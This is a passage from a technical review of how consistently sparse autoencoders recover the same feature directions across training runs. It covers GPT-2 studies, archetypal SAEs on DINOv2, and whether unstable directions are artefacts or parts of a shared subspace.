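With 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference but shared less than half of its directions, so good reconstruction doesn't require the same directions.

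These percentages don't measure agreement between two independent runs with equal data. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs the study gives as examples, the direction has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. Shared starting weights could also help explain why so many directions had the same partner for encoder and decoder when so few were closely aligned.

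The study also proves that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random part of it and one trained on all of it converge to the same directions. But the proof assumes that only one set of directions minimises the training loss and that training finds it, and both assumptions are in doubt.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each direction, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a direction had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of directions had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent.

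This agreement is much better than Paulo and Belrose found. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several directions to share a partner, but this hardly matters, because they got nearly the same matches with a one-to-one rule. However, they ignored the encoder vectors and used smaller SAEs on a different model. Longer training reduced the share of directions that rarely reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

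### Tying directions to the data

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the directions they can choose. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, do this for image models. They first use k-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The SAE's decoder directions are the rows of

D = WC + Λ.

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. The correction Λ lets a direction move a short distance away from that average. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

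For example, if the only centres are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then without Λ every direction must lie on the line segment between them. The SAE can learn (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1), the change from one centre to the other. A strict archetypal SAE therefore can't represent some concept directions that describe a change. It may also miss rare concepts, because a cluster centre averages them with more common ones.

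The table compares an archetypal SAE that includes Λ with an ordinary TopK SAE on the image model DINOv2. Both have 2,000 directions. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the directions of two runs after matching them one-to-one.

| Measure | TopK | Archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average cosine with the nearest real activation | 0.45 | 0.94 |
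| Highest cosine between two directions in one SAE | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Stability rises a lot, and reconstruction gets only slightly worse. One drawback is that at least two of the archetypal directions are near-duplicates (last row). The archetypal directions also have more in common overall. A single axis accounts for about 17 per cent of their total squared length, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK. Fel and colleagues count this as a sign of useful structure, but it also means the directions are less varied.

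The gain in stability may be weak evidence that independent searches converge. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the archetypal runs all start from the same cluster centres. W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each direction begins at one centre, and two runs have identical directions before training. High stability then shows only that training did not move them far apart, whereas the TopK runs had to converge from different random starts. A fair comparison would give each archetypal run its own starting directions, or give all the TopK runs the same ones.

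Archetypal SAEs also did better on a test that used known answers rather than agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20 and checked whether each object had a direction that was active only when the object was present. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. The gap is larger than it looks, because a direction that is never active would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on set size.

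Agreement between runs is not enough to show that directions are meaningful. PCA gives the same directions every time, yet people found them much harder to recognise than those of NMF.

### Artefacts, or parts of a larger set?

A direction that appears in one run but not the next may be an artefact of the random start, or it may be real, with each run finding only some of a larger set. Paulo and Belrose found examples that suggest the second explanation. One direction responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it scored 0.87, even though the direction paired with it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

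A high description score is weak evidence that a direction reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and many of the directions still scored high. But far fewer directions reappeared consistently across runs on the random model than on the trained model, so the stable directions in the trained model reflect something it learned.

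When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35 per cent of directions appeared in only one. If each run found 42 per cent of one large set of directions, and every direction were equally easy to find, the chance of eight further runs all missing a given direction would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent. So either the set includes many directions that are very hard to find, or many of the directions are artefacts. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the curve that fitted best did not fall to zero.

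The directions that rarely reappear also have less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of them, which changed reconstruction and next-token predictions only slightly. Removing a quarter as many stable directions did much more damage, although the stable ones were active only about 2.4 times as often. Descriptions of the unstable directions mentioned fragments of words more often (39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones). These results fit the idea that the unstable directions are artefacts, but removing a real concept that is rare or narrow would also have little effect on average.

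A third possibility, similar to the rotation example, is that two runs find the same region of feature space but divide it along different axes. To show that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Directions for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although all 20 features were real.

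In GPT-2, the unstable directions of one run span a subspace that also fits the unstable directions of other runs well. But the subspace is large, with an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the dimensions. All the runs use the same activations, so some overlap would be likely even if the individual directions were arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support this explanation but do not prove that it accounts for every unstable direction.

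They also combined several runs by pooling the directions, removing near-duplicates and initializing a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable directions. This training also moved some of the pooled directions towards ones that fewer runs find, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.
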